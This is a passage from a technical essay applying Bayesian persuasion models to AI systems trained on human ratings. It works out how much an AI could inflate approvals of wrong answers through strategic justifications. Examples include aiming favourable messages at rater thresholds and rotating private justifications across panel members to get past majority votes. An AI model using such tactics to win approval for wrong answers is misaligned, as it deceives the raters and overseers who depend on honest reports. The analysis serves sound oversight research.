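The same calculation for other levels of accuracy, with even stakes and 1,000 answers, gives:

| Accuracy of the check | Correct approved | Wrong approved | Rater's net gain | Net gain from the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 70% | 300 | 129 | 171 | 0 |
| 75% | 244 | 194 | 50 | 50 |
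| 80% | 267 | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 293 | 93 | 200 | 200 |

When the check's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the rater loses more than two-thirds of their gain. Up to an accuracy of about 71% (1/√2), the AI gets the most approvals by making its favourable message strong enough that the rater approves even when the answer fails the check. With a 70% accurate check, the message has to be right 70% of the time. Above 71%, making the message this strong would lose the AI too many approvals, so it relies mainly on answers that pass the check.

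*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives an example in which a school grades students and an employer interviews them. One student in five is good, and the employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good. When the interview's accuracy passes 1/√2 (about 71%), the employer's gain drops to zero. Between that level and 80%, a more accurate interview helps the school, because candidates who interview well become easier to recommend. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable interviews, since these push schools to disclose more.

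The figures for wrong approvals assume an AI that maximizes total approvals. Without a check, an AI that maximizes only wrong approvals has the same best signal, but with a check its best signal can differ. With the 70% check, it would reveal nothing, and the rater would approve every answer that passed, including 210 wrong answers instead of 129. In the other rows, both kinds of AI get the same number of wrong answers approved.

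### Should the AI see the result?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver can't tell the sender what they have found before the sender chooses a signal. If the AI could see the result of the 80% check first, approvals would rise from 43.3% to 50%, and wrong approvals from 16.7% to 20%. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 correct and 140 wrong ones pass the check, and the rater approves them all without any persuasion. Of the 620 that fail, 60 are correct, and the AI can get those approved along with 60 wrong ones. An AI that could predict the result would have the same advantage.

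Asking the rater for the result is less effective, because the rater may not answer truthfully. Under the policy just described, a rater whose check passed would do better to say it failed, because the AI's message would then be more informative. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that a sender gains nothing by tailoring its signal to what the receiver reports. Their model has two actions for the receiver and linear payoffs, but the receiver's private information is about their own preferences, not the quality of what is on offer.

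Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, come closer to modeling a rater who can check the answer. Their receiver has private information about quality, which can take a range of values, and the sender again gains nothing by asking the receiver to report that information. The sender does best by recommending items of middling quality most strongly and grouping the very good with the rather bad, leaving the receiver to judge that group from its own information.

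In one example, a customer should buy a product only if its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 3/4. The platform persuades every customer to buy products whose quality is near 3/4. The best products get the same lukewarm message as much worse ones, because customers are likely to have favorable information about the best products already. An AI using this strategy would argue hardest for borderline answers, so the rater could not treat a lukewarm justification as a sign of a bad answer.

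### When the rater decides whether to check

So far the rater has checked every answer without effort. If checking takes effort, the rater can read the message first and then decide whether checking is worthwhile. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their judge would benefit from even a little more information after the favourable message, because that message leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

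Suppose a check reveals the truth for certain and takes effort worth a tenth of what the rater gains from a right approval. With even stakes, checking an answer they would otherwise approve avoids an expected loss of 1−μ times that gain, where μ is the probability that the answer is correct. The rater therefore approves without checking only if μ is at least 0.9. If the AI aims lower, the rater checks and approves only correct answers. The AI does best to aim for exactly 0.9, which gets 300 correct answers and 33 wrong ones approved without any checks. The option to check has the same effect as committing to a standard of 0.9 but requires no commitment, because checking a weaker message is in the rater's own interest.

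A weak check deters the AI much less. If it takes the same effort but catches only half of the wrong answers, the AI prefers to let the rater use it. By the same method, the rater checks 750 answers and approves 525, including 225 wrong ones. The rater's gain of 75 just offsets the effort of checking.

Deterrence also depends on commitment. If the rater never checked, an AI free to choose each message would always send the favourable one. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* studies costly inspection of such a sender's claims. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the best cases make precise, true claims, and senders with the worst cases imitate them. The receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders with middling cases make a vague claim, which the receiver never inspects.

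*Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) finds that a sender with commitment reveals more when the receiver chooses whether to check than when checking is automatic. In the paper's example, a platform recommends products priced at 0.6, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If customers can't check, the platform recommends every product with quality above 0.2, and customers gain nothing on average. If they can pay 0.01 for a 90% chance of learning the quality, it recommends only products with quality above 0.34. Sales fall from 80% of products to about 52%, and customers gain on average. The platform does worse as checking gets cheaper.

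Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, report the opposite effect for a sender who addresses a large audience. Audience members read a public message and then decide whether to verify it, which is harder for some than for others. The sender can withhold hard evidence but not falsify it. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that easier fact-checking makes the sender's best public message less informative, because bold claims invite scrutiny.

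Their proof does not establish this. In their payoff formula, the audience's uncertainty lowers the sender's payoff by (1−λ)²μ(1−μ), where λ is the share of people who check. This loss is zero when the audience is certain, so without the restriction on evidence the sender does best to reveal everything, however easy or hard checking is. With the restriction, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that the effect is ambiguous if the sender can only disclose evidence or stay silent. When they also allow unverifiable messages, their proof relies on the same argument as the unrestricted case. Their sender also does best when the audience's average action is close to a target that depends on the truth, whereas an AI trained on approval is rewarded when the rater approves, whatever the truth is. Yang's model, with one receiver who accepts or rejects, is much closer to the rating task.

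## What changes when ratings are graded or raters differ in strictness?

So far, the AI's reward has jumped from 0 to 1 when the rater's belief reaches a single known threshold, which is why persuasion can increase it. If the reward rises in proportion to the rater's belief, the AI gains nothing by choosing its messages strategically. Graded ratings, raters who differ in strictness and inconsistent raters fall between these two cases, and each reduces what the AI can gain in the standard example.

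### Paying for the rater's stated probability

Suppose raters report the probability that an answer is correct, and the AI's reward is that number. If the raters reason correctly, their reports average to p, so in the standard example the AI earns 0.3 per answer whatever it says. It can earn more only by getting more answers right.

A curved reward changes this. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender if its payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and that silence is best if the payoff is concave. A convex curve bends upwards, so spreading beliefs out towards 0 and 1 raises the average reward. A concave curve bends downwards, so spreading them out lowers it. These are the average rewards at p = 0.3:

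| Reward at posterior q | Silence | Best signal for a threshold of 0.5 | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (linear) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| q² (convex) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| √q (concave) | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The linear reward gives the AI no reason to mislead the rater, but no reason to inform them either.

Some natural scoring rules are concave in the judge's probability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses two of them to score an AI that argues for an answer. One is the logarithm of the probability the judge then gives that answer, and the other is a squared-error penalty called the Brier score. With p = 0.3, an AI that reveals nothing averages a Brier score of −0.98, while one that reveals the truth averages −1.4. The paper uses the scores to compare the rewards for true and false arguments and does not train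 a model on them, but training on the Brier score could favour arguments that tell the rater nothing.

A developer who later learns which answers were correct can avoid the problem by scoring the rater's probability against the truth. If the penalty is the squared error, the AI's average reward at a posterior of q is −q(1−q), which is convex. The AI then gets an average reward of −0.21 if it stays silent and 0 if it discloses fully.

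### Would a convex reward make an AI honest?

Developers could reward the AI according to a convex function of the rater's belief, even if the developers never learn the truth. In theory, the AI would then disclose everything it knows.

The main objection is that real messages may do more than change beliefs by Bayes' rule. An AI can also flatter, intimidate or exhaust the rater. A convex reward favors extreme beliefs, so it gives an AI that can produce certainty without evidence more reason to do so. Under q², moving a rater's belief from 0.9 to 1 raises the AI's reward by 0.19, compared with 0.1 under the linear reward.

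Milder departures from Bayes' rule can also undo the proposal. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) considers receivers whose belief is a fixed transformation of the correct posterior, and concludes that no single strategy is optimal for every way people update. As an invented example, suppose credulous raters report the cube root of the correct posterior, so they say 0.5 when it is only 0.125. The reward q² then equals the correct posterior raised to the power 2/3. Because this function is concave, the AI's expected reward is higher if it stays silent (0.45) than if it discloses everything (0.30). A steeper reward, such as q⁴, would restore the incentive to disclose, but the developer would have to know how credulous the raters are.

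The proposal also needs a precise question for the rater to hold a belief about. "Is this answer correct?" is precise enough, but for a complicated plan, choosing which belief to reward may be much harder.

### If the AI also values approval itself

Rewarding accurate stated probabilities removes the jump only if the AI doesn't care about the decision that follows. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI that reports its confidence that an action will succeed. A scoring rule rewards it for accuracy once the outcome is known, but the AI also values being allowed to act, which depends on the same report. They prove that, unless approval is worth too much relative to accuracy, the overseer's best approval rule is never linear in the reported confidence, and so gives the AI a reason to misreport.

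The overseer can allow for this exaggeration because it is predictable. Suppose the AI's penalty for exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, approval is worth 0.09 to it, and the overseer wants to approve actions that are at least 50% likely to succeed. The overseer should then require a report of at least 0.8. If the AI's true confidence is 0.5, reporting 0.8 brings a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, which approval just offsets. If its true confidence is 0.4, the penalty is 0.16, which is more than approval is worth. The overseer therefore approves exactly the right actions, although many of the reports are inflated. But the overseer must know how much approval is worth to the AI to set this threshold, and the penalty works only if outcomes eventually become known.

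### A mix of lenient and strict raters

Suppose again that raters can only approve or reject. Half of them have a threshold of 0.5 and the other half 0.8, and the AI doesn't know which kind it faces. Its payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5, 0.5 for posteriors from 0.5 up to 0.8, and 1 for posteriors of 0.8 or higher.

The best target is the posterior with the steepest line from the origin to the payoff. Its slope is 0.5/0.5 = 1 at the first step and 1/0.8 = 1.25 at the second, so the AI aims for a posterior of 0.8. Both kinds of rater then approve the same 37.5% of answers, and wrong approvals make up 7.5% of all answers, compared with 30% if every rater were lenient.

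If a share s of the raters is strict, the first slope becomes 2(1−s). It falls below 1.25 once s exceeds 37.5%, and the AI then switches targets:

| Strict raters | AI's target | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 37% | 0.5 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 38% | 0.8 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 30% | 7.5% |

For any two thresholds above the base rate, the AI switches from writing for the lenient raters to writing for the strict ones when the strict share reaches 1 minus the lower threshold divided by the higher one. Below that share, strict raters reject everything, including correct answers. Above it, they protect the lenient raters too, because the AI has to meet the higher threshold. The closer the two thresholds are, the fewer strict raters it takes to change the AI's behaviour. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6,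 one strict rater in six is enough, though the AI can then still get 20% of all answers wrongly approved.

The protection depends on the AI not knowing how strict its rater is. If it could recognise strict raters, it would aim at 0.5 for the lenient half and 0.8 for the strict half, and wrong approvals would average 18.75% instead of 7.5%. A model could do this if it can infer raters' strictness from how they write their questions.

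The result also depends on the AI maximizing all approvals, whether the answers are right or wrong. An AI that maximized only wrong approvals would ignore the strict half of the raters and aim for the 0.5 threshold, getting 15% of all answers wrongly approved. That is the ceiling for the mixed pool, and the AI that maximizes all approvals stays below it. With one known threshold, both AIs would reach the same ceiling on wrong approvals.

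### Thresholds spread across a population

*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) works out the general case for a city that wants to deter drivers from parking illegally. In its opening example, an inspector is nearby a quarter of the time, and a driver parks illegally if she thinks the chance of a sanction is below one-third. Because the driver has a single threshold, the ceiling formula applies, and well-chosen warnings deter her (1/4)/(1/3) = 75% of the time.

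If drivers differ, let F(q) be the share whose threshold is q or lower. These drivers are deterred at a belief of q, so F is the city's payoff curve, and the best the city can achieve is the height of F's concave envelope. Hernández and Neeman point out that the problem is mathematically the same for a single driver whose threshold is drawn at random from F. Likewise, the AI needs to know only how strictness is distributed among its raters.

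The spread of raters' thresholds can matter as much as their average. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75. The envelope is then a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the AI does best by revealing the truth. Out of 1,000 answers, it gets the 300 correct ones approved and no wrong ones. If every rater had a threshold of exactly 0.75, it would also get 100 wrong answers approved. With evenly spread thresholds, each increase in the posterior above 0.5 wins over more raters, so the AI gains by raising it all the way to 1.

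If F is concave, the AI can't gain from persuasion. F is concave when many raters approve on weak evidence and each further increase in the posterior wins over fewer raters.

### Why graded scales work the same way

Suppose a rater gives an answer 0, ½ or 1 point, with cut-offs at posteriors of 0.5 and 0.8. At every posterior, the AI's average payoff is the same as with an even mix of lenient and strict raters, because half a point from every rater averages the same as a full point from half of them. The AI therefore aims for a posterior of 0.8 and earns 0.375 points on average.

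With more grades, the staircase approaches a straight line. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of possible actions grows. If raters round their posterior to the nearest of Wen and colleagues' five confidence levels, which are 25 points apart, and the AI's reward is the rating, then at p = 0.3 the AI earns 0.25 by staying silent and 0.425 with the best signal. Rounding can raise a rating by at most half a step, so the average rating can't exceed p plus half a step. On a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 1, the limit at p = 0.3 would be 0.305.

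Developers lose this advantage if they convert the grades back into approvals. If they count 75% and 100% as approval, as Wen and colleagues did, rounding sets the approval threshold at 0.625. The AI can then get 48% of answers approved, including wrong answers that make up 18% of the total.

### Raters who are inconsistent

A rater's threshold may also vary from one answer to the next because of tiredness or inattention. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, model this with a logistic curve, so that the probability of approval rises smoothly with the posterior. As an example, take a curve centred at 0.5 with a slope parameter of 10:

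probability of approval at posterior q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(q − 0.5))).

This rater approves an answer half the time when their posterior probability that it is correct is 0.5, about 12% of the time when it is 0.3, and 0.7% of the time when they know the answer is wrong.

The curve is S-shaped, and its envelope starts with a straight line from the point at q = 0 that just touches the curve higher up. The line touches the curve where their slopes are equal, at a posterior of about 0.68, and its height at p = 0.3 is about 0.38. The AI therefore attaches the favourable message to the 300 correct answers and 144 wrong ones, and the rater approves 85% of these 444.

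The same calculation for other amounts of noise gives:

| Slope parameter | Target posterior | Wrong answers favoured, out of 700 | Approval rate | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.62 | 182 | 44% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 144 | 38% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 117 | 36% | 13.2% |

Feng and colleagues prove that the sender's best signal reveals more to a noisier receiver, as long as the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth. In the table, the favourable message becomes more reliable as noise increases. But a very noisy rater makes poor use of it, and between slopes of 10 and 5, wrong approvals start to rise again because the rater accidentally approves more answers that are obviously wrong.

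The AI must also be able to send different messages with different wrong answers. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) shows that the best signal may need randomisation when the payoff is S-shaped and the states are discrete, such as "correct" and "wrong". If the AI had to send the same message with every wrong answer, its best option at a slope of 10 would be full disclosure, which gives a 30% approval rate. A language model that samples its text can randomise easily.

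An AI that doesn't know how noisy the rater is can still do fairly well. Feng and colleagues show that a signal designed for a perfectly consistent rater always gets the AI at least half of what it could get if it knew the noise level. At a slope of 10, aiming at 0.5 gets 30% of answers approved, compared with the 38% possible if the AI knew the slope. The guarantee does not hold if the AI values approval differently depending on whether the answer is correct.

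### If the AI has no idea how strict raters are

In the examples so far, the AI has known the distribution of thresholds or at least the point they centre on. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender that doesn't have even a probability distribution over the receiver's preferences. The sender's regret is how much higher its approval rate could have been if it had known those preferences. It chooses the signal that minimizes its largest possible regret.

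If the AI knows only that raters prefer correct answers, the smallest regret it can guarantee is 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, for any base rate up to 1/e. To achieve this, it randomly chooses what share of answers to favour, from 37% to 100%, with smaller shares more likely. The favoured answers always include every correct one, and the AI uses a different message for each share, so the rater can tell how selective it is being.

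In the standard example, this policy gets a rater with a threshold of 0.5 to approve 23% of answers, compared with 60% if the AI knew the threshold. Wrong approvals fall from 30% to 8.5% of all answers. If the AI didn't even know whether raters preferred correct or wrong answers, the guaranteed regret would rise to 50 percentage points.

Babichenko and colleagues also give a formula for the share of the best possible approval rate that the AI can guarantee. If the AI knows that raters prefer correct answers, this share is 1/(1 + ln(1/p)), which is 45% at p = 0.3 and 18% at p = 0.01. The AI therefore loses relatively more from its ignorance when it is rarely right.

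*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) considers a more cautious sender, who knows only the average threshold and prepares for the worst distribution with that average. If the average is 0.5, thresholds might be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The AI's approval rate would then be linear in the rater's belief that the answer is right, so every signal would get 30% approval in the standard example. No signal can therefore guarantee more than 30%, and the AI can guarantee 30% by telling the truth.

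The AI is unlikely to be completely ignorant of raters' strictness, because it learns how strict they tend to be from thousands of ratings during training. A developer could keep the AI uncertain by changing the mix of raters, but only until the AI adapts through further training.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters often compare two answers instead of approving one, and each answer's chance of winning then depends on how convincing the other is. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) analyses this contest between senders who are each rewarded only for being chosen. With two senders and p at most 0.5, in equilibrium each sender spreads the rater's posteriors evenly between 0 and 2p. An answer with posterior q then wins with probability q/(2p), so the payoff is linear up to 2p and neither sender can gain by changing its signal.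 The paper's formula gives a probability of 4p/3 that the chosen answer is correct. In the standard example that is 40%, compared with 30% for a random choice and 51% if both senders revealed the truth. Because the rater has to choose one of the answers, the other 60% of choices are wrong, even though the rater learns something from both senders. More competitors lead to more disclosure, and *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) proves that each sender's disclosure becomes complete as the number of senders grows without limit.

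## Do panels of raters or batches of answers change the ceiling?

In the standard example, the AI can get more wrong answers past a two-of-three majority than past a single rater, but only if the three raters see different justifications. The ceiling on wrong approvals then rises from 30% to 45% of all answers. Asking one rater to judge many claims at once never raises the ceiling for each claim, and can lower it when the claims are related.

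### When the whole panel sees the same justification

Suppose n raters vote on each answer and the panel approves it if at least m of them vote yes. If they all read the same justification and have the same threshold, they reach the same posterior and vote the same way, so the panel behaves like one rater. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) applies the numbers from the standard example to a government that wants a three-member committee to ban cars on certain days. With one public message, the government can get the ban passed 60% of the time, as it could with a single voter.

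If the raters' thresholds differ and m of them must approve, the AI only has to convince the m-th most lenient rater, because the more lenient ones will then approve too. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) describes this as the sender's best public strategy. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and a two-of-three rule, the panel acts like a single rater with a threshold of 0.6.

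### When each rater sees a different justification

Suppose the AI can write a separate justification for each rater, and each rater judges on their own message alone. The single-rater limit still applies to each of them. In the standard example, that limit is 300 wrong answers out of 1,000, so across three raters the AI can attach at most 900 favourable messages to wrong answers.

A wrong answer needs only two votes to pass, so a third favourable message would be wasted on it. The AI can get 900/2 = 450 wrong answers through by rotating which two raters it persuades:

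| Answers | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable | 300 |
| Wrong | Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable | 150 |
| Wrong | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | 150 |
| Wrong | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable | 150 |
| Wrong | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 250 |

Each rater gets the favourable message for 300 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, so their posterior that such an answer is correct is exactly 0.5, and they approve it. The panel approves 750 answers, or 75%, including 9/14 of the wrong ones.

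The same counting works for any panel. If f is the highest false-approval rate for one rater, n raters can receive favourable messages for at most nf wrong approvals per wrong answer, and each wrong answer that passes uses up at least m of them. The highest share of wrong answers that can pass is therefore

min(1, nf/m).

Kerman and colleagues prove this for a threshold of one half. In the standard example, f = 3/7, and the formula gives:

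| Approvals needed | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong and approved (share of all answers) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 64% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 of 5 | 71% | 50% | 80% |
| 51 of 101 | 85% | 59% | 89% |
| 4 of 5 | 54% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 43% | 30% | 60% |

Larger panels that decide by majority vote give less protection, because the AI can leave nearly half of the raters unpersuaded on each wrong answer. If one approval is enough, the AI can get every answer approved. Salcedo, who studies private conversations between a sender and many receivers, gives the example of a job applicant who can apply to many firms but needs only one offer.

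The panel's approvals are also less reliable than each member's. Half of the answers each rater approves are wrong, compared with 60% of the answers the panel approves by a two-of-three vote. The guarantee that at most a share 1−t of a single rater's approved answers are wrong does not hold for a majority vote.

One strict rater lowers the panel's limit considerably. *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2017) gives a formula for raters who differ in how often the AI can mislead them. Under a two-of-three rule, the panel's limit is half the sum of the three raters' individual limits or the sum of the two smallest, whichever is less. Replacing one of the three raters with someone whose threshold is 0.9 changes the individual limits to 300, 300 and 33, and the panel's limit falls from 450 wrong approvals to 317.

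### How much coordination does the AI need?

In the rotating scheme, the AI has to coordinate the messages it sends to different raters. Kerman and colleagues also consider messages that are independent once we know whether the proposal is good. In the standard example, each rater gets the favourable message for 3/7 of the wrong answers, chosen independently for each rater. At least two of the three raters get it for 39% of the wrong answers, so the panel approves 58% of all answers, slightly fewer than with one shared message.

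A language model can do better than this without knowing who is reading. Suppose it selects 400 of the wrong answers and writes a new justification of each for every rater, independently making each justification favourable with probability 3/4. Each rater again sees about 300 wrong answers with a favourable justification. At least two of three raters see a favourable justification for 84% of the 400 answers, so about 338 wrong answers pass, compared with 300 when all raters see the same justification. Sampling a new justification for each rater can therefore be enough to push a panel above the single-rater ceiling.

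Developers can prevent this by showing every rater the same text, or by rewarding the AI for the share of raters who approve instead of for winning the vote. Each rater approves at most 60% of answers, so the average can't exceed 60% either. The rotating scheme reaches exactly 60%, because each of the 450 wrong answers gets only two-thirds of the reward.

*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) shows that if each additional approval is worth more to the sender when other raters have approved too, the sender should make the favourable messages coincide as much as possible. For identical raters, this means sending everyone the same message.

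### Unanimity and vetoes

If all n raters must approve, then m = n and the formula gives f, the single-rater limit. Every answer that passes must persuade the first rater, who can be persuaded on only 300 wrong answers, and adding other raters doesn't lower that limit.

A single veto has the same effect. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, prove that when each voter judges only from their own message, a public message is the sender's best choice exactly when some voter has a veto. In their example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve an acquisition that they think has a one-in-three chance of being profitable. Approval takes four of seven votes. If the largest shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, private messages can raise the probability of approval to 11/12. If the largest shareholder buys one more vote, nothing can pass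 without them, and the probability drops to 2/3, the same as with a single voter.

Against a fully informed AI, a unanimity rule rejects no correct answers, because all the raters get the favourable message for every correct answer. But real raters also make mistakes. If each of three raters independently rejected 10% of correct answers by accident, a unanimity rule would reject 27% of them and a two-of-three rule would reject less than 3%. A rule that gave one rater a veto and required approval from at least one other would reject about 11%.

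### Raters who consider when their vote matters

A rater who knows the rotating scheme and cares about the panel's decision should reject the answer even after receiving the favourable message. If the answer is correct, both colleagues will approve it, so the rater's vote changes nothing. If it is wrong, exactly one colleague will approve it, so the rater's vote decides the outcome. The vote therefore matters only when the answer is wrong. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

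Kerman and colleagues calculate what the sender can achieve when each voter must find it best to follow their message, given that the others follow theirs. Unless the vote must be unanimous, the sender does best to persuade m+1 voters, one more than necessary, so that no single vote is decisive. The limit on wrong answers that pass becomes min(1, nf/(m+1)). For a two-of-three panel, the AI has to persuade all three raters, which brings the approval ceiling back to 60%. For three of five, it has to persuade four, and wrong approvals fall from 50% of all answers to 37.5%, which is still above the single-rater ceiling. In large panels, having to persuade one extra rater makes almost no difference.

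The restriction to raters who follow their own evidence is necessary because strategic voting also allows much worse outcomes. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, point out that in the sender's best equilibrium, everyone votes for the proposal whatever message they receive. No voter can change that result alone under a majority rule, so none has a reason to deviate.

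How the developer pays a panel of raters largely determines which assumption fits them. A rater who earns a bonus for each of their own correct judgements should approve whenever their posterior is at least 0.5, whether or not their vote is decisive. Raters behave this way in the rotating scheme, so paying for individual accuracy leaves the panel vulnerable to that scheme. Paying for the accuracy of the panel's decision would give raters a reason to think about their colleagues' messages, but it would also weaken each rater's incentive to judge carefully.

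Separate messages can still help the sender when strategic voters differ from one another. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies a majority vote in which voters personally lose something by supporting the proposal, and some lose more than others. Private messages get the proposal adopted more often than public ones, and voters who lose less are more likely to support it when it is the wrong choice. But the sender can't get it adopted every time if no voter would choose it when deciding alone and without persuasion.

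### Raters who compare notes

If all the raters show each other their messages, the AI might as well send one shared message. Partial sharing has less predictable effects. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) describes a three-member board that needs two votes to hire an executive, with a one-in-three chance that the candidate is good. The chief executive can get the hire approved with probability 5/6 when the members don't talk. If two of them compare messages, a mismatch reveals that the candidate is bad, and the probability falls to 2/3, the same as with a shared message.

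In larger groups, the sender can often design its messages to allow for such conversations. Kerman and Tenev find that some networks, including certain chains and circles of voters who talk only to their neighbours, leave the sender's maximum unchanged. The maximum falls when one person hears from everyone, because someone who sees every message is hard to persuade. Adding a connection to a network sometimes even helps the sender. A developer relying on discussion would therefore do better to have the whole panel share its messages.

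### Judging many claims at once

A rater may have to judge many claims in one long response. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the rater judges n claims, answering yes to each one whose posterior probability is at least 0.5, and the AI wants as many yeses as possible. This problem has the same structure as a panel reading one shared message, except that each panel member would answer a different question.

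The single-answer ceiling applies to each claim, so if claim i has a probability p_i of being true, the expected number of yeses is at most

M = the sum of min(1, 2p_i) over all the claims.

For ten claims that are each 30% likely to be true, M is 6 yeses, of which at most 3 are wrong on average. Grouping the claims in one response can't raise this limit, however the claims are related.

If the claims are independent, the AI can reach the limit by using the best single-answer signal for each claim separately. A message about one claim then doesn't change the rater's belief in the others. The AI can also reach the limit if the claims are either all true or all false, because one message can cover the whole set. Other kinds of correlation can keep the AI below the limit, because the rater reads everything, and a message that lowers their belief in one claim may change their belief in others.

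### An example where the AI falls short

Yachbes and Tardos construct a set of six claims with only six possible combinations of truth values:

| Probability | Claims that are true |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 20% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10% | 1, 4, 5 |
| 10% | 1, 5, 6 |
| 10% | 1, 4, 6 |

Claim 3 is true 40% of the time and each of the others 50%, so the claim-by-claim limit is 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 yeses.

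To reach it, the AI would need a yes to claim 3 in 80% of cases and a yes to the other five claims every time. The posteriors of those five claims each average 0.5 and could never fall below 0.5, so they would have to equal 0.5 after every message. When the rater says no to claim 3, that claim would have to be certainly false, because the AI needs every case in which it is true to support a yes. But whenever claim 3 is false, at least three of the other five claims are true, so their posteriors can't all be 0.5. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's actual maximum is 5.

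The rater can benefit from this shortfall. Using only the prior, they would judge 3.1 of the six claims correctly on average. One of the AI's optimal signals raises this to 3.9, about 1.26 times as many (exactly 39/31).

This is the rater's best case, though. If the rater says yes when indifferent, the AI can also get 5 yeses by saying nothing, because five of the claims start at exactly 0.5. The rater then judges only 3.1 claims correctly. Both strategies earn the AI the same reward, so we have no reason to expect training on that reward to produce the more helpful signal.

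### Why the rater's gain has a limit

Yachbes and Tardos also prove that a signal that is optimal for the AI makes the rater at most 3/2 times as accurate as they would be from the prior alone. Let P be the expected number of true claims and S the expected number of yeses under the AI's best signal. Let R be the expected number of claims the rater judges correctly under that signal, and R₀ the expected number they would judge correctly from the prior alone.

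The proof starts by adding the rater's correct judgements to the AI's yeses. For a false claim, the rater either says no, which is correct, or says yes, which pleases the AI, so the claim adds exactly 1 to the total. A true claim adds 2 if the rater says yes and 0 otherwise. The total is therefore at most n + P, which gives

R ≤ n + P − S.

With only the prior, the rater judges R₀ = n + P − M claims correctly. Substituting this gives R ≤ R₀ + (M − S). For each yes the AI falls short of the claim-by-claim limit, the rater can gain at most one correct judgement. In the six-claim example, the AI falls short by 0.8 yeses and the rater gains 0.8 correct judgements.

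The AI's shortfall, M − S, is at most (M − P)/2. The AI can use a batch version of the pairing scheme described earlier, in which it draws a second set of truth values at random from the prior. The rater then says yes to every claim that is true in at least one of the two sets, which always gets the AI at least halfway from P to M.

M − P equals n − R₀, the number of mistakes the rater would make from the prior alone. A signal that is optimal for the AI can therefore prevent at most half of those mistakes. Since guessing from the prior gets at least half of the claims right, R is at most 3/2 R₀.

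Under this general bound, a rater judging ten independent claims, each 30% likely to be true, could improve from 7 correct judgements to 8.5. But the AI reaches its limit when claims are independent, so the rater stays at 7. Yachbes and Tardos show that the rater also gains little when claims are nearly independent. If every combination of truth values is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the rater gains at most 0.05 correct judgements per claim. The largest possible ratio for any set of claims is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

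### One verdict for a whole response

Raters often approve or reject a response as a whole, and this can change the ceiling much more than correlation does. Suppose each response contains ten independent claims, each 30% likely to be true, and the rater approves it if they expect at least half of its claims to be true. About 15% of responses contain five or more true claims. The AI can recommend all of these, along with some that contain four, until the recommended responses average five true claims. The rater therefore approves at most 21% of responses.

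Wrong claims in the responses the rater accepts make up 10.5% of all claims, compared with 30% when the rater judges each claim separately. The share of claims that are true and accepted also falls from 30% to 10.5%, because most true claims are in responses that are mainly false.

This protection works only if the AI can't control which claims appear together. If it can rearrange them, it can make 60% of the responses contain five true claims and five false ones each, and fill the rest with false claims. The rater then approves 60% of responses, and wrong claims in approved responses again make up 30% of all claims.

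## When can wrong answers be approved more often than the ceiling allows?

The ceiling on wrong approvals is guaranteed only if the rater knows the signal and updates by Bayes' rule. If the AI secretly picks the best of several drafts, or the rater gives too little weight to the base rate, more than 30% of all answers in the standard example can be both wrong and approved. Even when the rater makes no mistake, the ceiling limits only the average over all the answers they can't tell apart, so wrong approvals can exceed it for some of those answers.

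### One model in a mixed pool

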